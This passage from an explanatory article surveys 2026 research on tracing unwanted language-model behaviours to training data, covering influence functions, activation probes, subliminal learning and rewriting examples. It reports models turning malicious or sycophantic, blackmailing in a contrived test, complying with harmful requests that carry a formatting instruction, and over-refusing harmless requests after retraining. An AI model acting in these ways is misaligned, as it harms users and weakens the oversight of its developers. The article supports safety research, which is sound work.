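Training on programming problems alone brought out most of the same behaviours but did not increase refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples most related to refusal, the model began to refuse. Refusal therefore does depend on the related examples, but there are thousands of them.

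Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the other behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant data brings that character out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an even earlier version of the model, which fits this explanation. But some of the measured change came from the model beginning to answer questions properly. Only 14.5% of its answers were usable before fine-tuning, compared with 49% afterwards.

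Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reports a similar problem with Gemini. Removing responses with undesirable properties from its fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. These properties included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

### Attribution by concept and by activation probe

An influence function normally traces one answer back to training examples, so it can favour examples that share the answer's words over examples that share its character. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a concept, such as malice or sycophancy. It represents the concept as a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes from a text. The more a text expresses the concept, the further its activations a extend along v. The method keeps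 the usual influence formula but measures influence on the projection v·a instead of on the log-probability of an answer.

Two cheaper scores leave out the gradients and the curvature:

- The projection difference is v·(a for the training response − a for the model's own response to the same prompt).
- The vector filter is v·a for the training response alone.

Suppose a training response has a projection of 2.0 on the direction for malice, and the model's own response has a projection of 1.9. Training on this example would teach the model almost nothing new, but the vector filter still gives it a high score of 2.0. The projection difference gives it a score of 0.1.

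Kowal and colleagues tested these methods by removing examples from four datasets and retraining. Half of each dataset was sound, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths solutions. For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, concept influence worked best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, the projection difference worked best on the opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where the mistakes don't resemble malicious text.

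Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and about 1,160 seconds with either gradient method. Kowal and colleagues recommend the slower methods when the training data and the unwanted behaviour concern very different subjects.

Rosser and Lee ran a similar check before testing their seven behaviours. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed the 6,000 examples each method chose.

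| Method for choosing examples to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 68% | 6.1% |
| Activation probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

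Their methods could therefore find a removable cause when there was one, which makes their failures on the broader behaviours more informative. The language model missed 163 pieces of bad advice, but these had no measurable effect among 5,837 ordinary conversations. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, 295 bad examples were enough when they were the only training data. So whether a small set is enough can depend on the rest of the training data.

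The method that best identifies bad examples may not be the best at finding influential ones. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. WildGuard distinguished good from bad advice almost perfectly, and EK-FAC was less accurate. But removing EK-FAC's top-ranked examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's.

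### Tracing a behaviour in real preference data

In the tests above, researchers knew which examples in the datasets were bad. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced an unwanted behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before preference training with DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. One example is a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Without the formatting instruction, both versions of the model refused.

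The method works as follows:

1. Collect 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards.
2. Feed both responses to the earlier model, average its activations over each response and subtract the refusal's average from the other. The mean of these differences is the probe.
3. For each preference pair, subtract the average activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one.
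4. Rank the pairs by the cosine of the angle between this difference and the probe.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO training.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

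Removing the pairs did not harm performance on tests of maths, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the responses slightly reduced maths performance. The probe cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read each pair.

This result supports the four premises better than the others do, except that 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the dataset, is more than a few. When Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs it tested, the gradient method and the language model did better than the probe. The probe's advantage therefore applies to removing a large group of pairs and may not extend to choosing a short list for people to read.

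Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real dataset, a collection of conversations written by volunteers in which 2% to 3% of the entries are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. This is a good way to choose data, but it discards 95% of the dataset and doesn't show that a few conversations caused the problem.

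Review lists also vary between models. Paulo and colleagues found that rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's ranking generally had a smaller effect on misalignment than filtering with OLMo's own. Developers who move to a new base model would therefore need to compute a new list.

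### What a reviewer can see

In each of Goodfire's five highest-ranked pairs, the prompt asks for explicit, crude or insulting text, and the preferred response complies while the rejected one refuses. These labels look reversed. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies, so the dataset contains examples that reward each behaviour. Deciding which labels are wrong still takes judgement, because one of the preferred responses refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

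Reading the bad career advice is less informative, because all of it is visibly bad. The ten most influential examples are mostly absurd. One is advice to explain an employment gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The ten least influential are often milder, such as a recommendation that an engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginner's course.

Blatant errors only partly explain why some examples have more influence than others. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other properties. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing by influence did. Removing the fifth of the examples that WildGuard ranked most harmful made no significant difference. The researchers have no convincing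 explanation for why certain examples are influential.

A list of high-scoring examples can look like an explanation even when it contains the wrong examples. Kowal and colleagues looked for the training examples behind an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. The influence function gave the highest scores to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while concept influence gave the highest scores to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. A reviewer who saw only the first list might conclude that legal texts had caused the problem. The second list is more plausible, but it could still be wrong, and Kowal and colleagues warn that people who read a few top examples can miss patterns or find the ones they expect. They therefore also retrained the model without whole groups of examples, and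 removing the groups chosen by concept influence had the larger effect.

Examples that look correct can also have unintended effects. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. They fitted a regression that predicts refusal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 75 interpretable features of its activations, then estimated how a training step on each example would change the coefficients. Some examples mainly affected features they were not meant to change. Retraining without those examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points. The regression is a rough guide. On harmful prompts, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

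### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that show no sign of it. In the best-known demonstration, from 2025, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the original model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. In a related case, training on Clarke and colleagues' number lists made a model answer in German, though the lists contained no German.

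Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, argue that the effects of a dataset may not be visible in its individual examples. Their theory starts from an approximate regularity in language models:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here s is a standing instruction to the model, p is a prompt and r is a response. The vector φ(s) has roughly 10,000 entries and does not depend on p or r. An instruction to love owls changes φ(s), so it slightly changes the probability of responses that have nothing to do with owls. Training on many of those responses can push a model towards the same φ(s), after which it also names owls as its favourite animal.

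A calculation shows why reading the examples doesn't help. Suppose each number list is 5% more likely to come from the owl-loving model than from the ordinary one. A single list is then almost no evidence of where it came from, even to someone who can calculate both probabilities exactly. But 1,000 independent lists together favour the owl-loving model by 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10²¹ to one. If the effect on training is also spread thinly across the lists, no small set of them is responsible, and deleting the highest-ranked ones would leave the trait in place.

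### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Even when attribution finds relevant examples, deleting them may be the wrong way to use them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing the same training examples, using four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of the fine-tuning data that most supported this behaviour and the 2.5% that most opposed it. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote the responses without changing the prompts. For comparison, they did the same to random examples.

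Deleting or doubling the examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Giving them other weights did no better. Rewriting their responses as refusals made the model decline more of the unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as answers made it decline fewer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison in OLMo 2 7B, this time for refusing harmful requests. The table shows safety scores on two tests for the examples that most supported refusal and for random ones. The first test uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A higher score means a safer model. The unchanged model scored 79.2% and 84.1%.

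| Change to 2.5% of the data | Jailbreak test, selected | Jailbreak test, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4% | 76.3% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double the weight | 77.9% | 79.3% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Rewrite to refuse | 88.0% | 79.5% | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite to comply | 33.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Selecting examples by influence clearly helped when the new responses were refusals, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that only look unsafe. Its score on a test of such requests fell from 51.6% to 25.2%. When the new responses complied with harmful requests, changing random examples did almost as much damage on the jailbreak test as changing the selected ones, so much of the damage came from the new responses, whichever prompts they followed.

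Rewriting probably has a larger effect because it adds a new training signal, while deletion only removes an old one. Suppose the model gives each token of the original response a probability of 0.9 and each token of the new response 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is −0.1 for each original token and −0.9 for each new one. Deleting the example removes the smaller gradient, and rewriting it also adds one nine times as large.

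Successful rewriting therefore shows that the examples' prompts are useful for training a different behaviour, but not that the original examples caused the unwanted one. The same applies to Goodfire's label swapping, which reduced harmful answers more than removing the same pairs did. Some of the extra reduction probably came from training the model to refuse on the 30,000 swapped pairs, not from no longer training it to comply.

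### When a short review list helps

A short list is most useful when it reveals a defect that many examples share. At one minute per pair, reading all 30,000 of Goodfire's flagged pairs would take 500 hours. Reading a random 100 of them and a random 100 from the rest of the dataset would take under three and a half hours. If 80 of the flagged pairs and only five of the others had reversed labels, the developers would have good reason to correct the whole flagged group or to look for a common source, such as Goodfire's four models.

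The comparison group matters because a list of bad examples can look convincing however they were chosen. A reviewer would find obvious faults in the 59 most influential pieces of career advice, but 59 random pieces would also be bad. Deleting the top 59 would probably leave the model almost as misaligned as before, since deleting the top 1,180 still left a misalignment rate of about 40%.

A list of top-ranked examples with no visible faults is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. The cause of the unwanted behaviour may be a trait that individual examples don't reveal, a planted document written in ordinary prose, or an influential example that the method ranked too low. Testing the trained model for the behaviour is more informative in these cases, though it can miss a backdoor.

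Before relying on a list, developers can run the removal test on it with prompts that weren't used in the attribution. If deleting the listed examples reduces the behaviour no more than deleting random ones, they haven't found a cause they can remove. They may still be able to change the behaviour by rewriting responses or adding examples that oppose it, but they need to check for side effects, such as the model refusing harmless requests.
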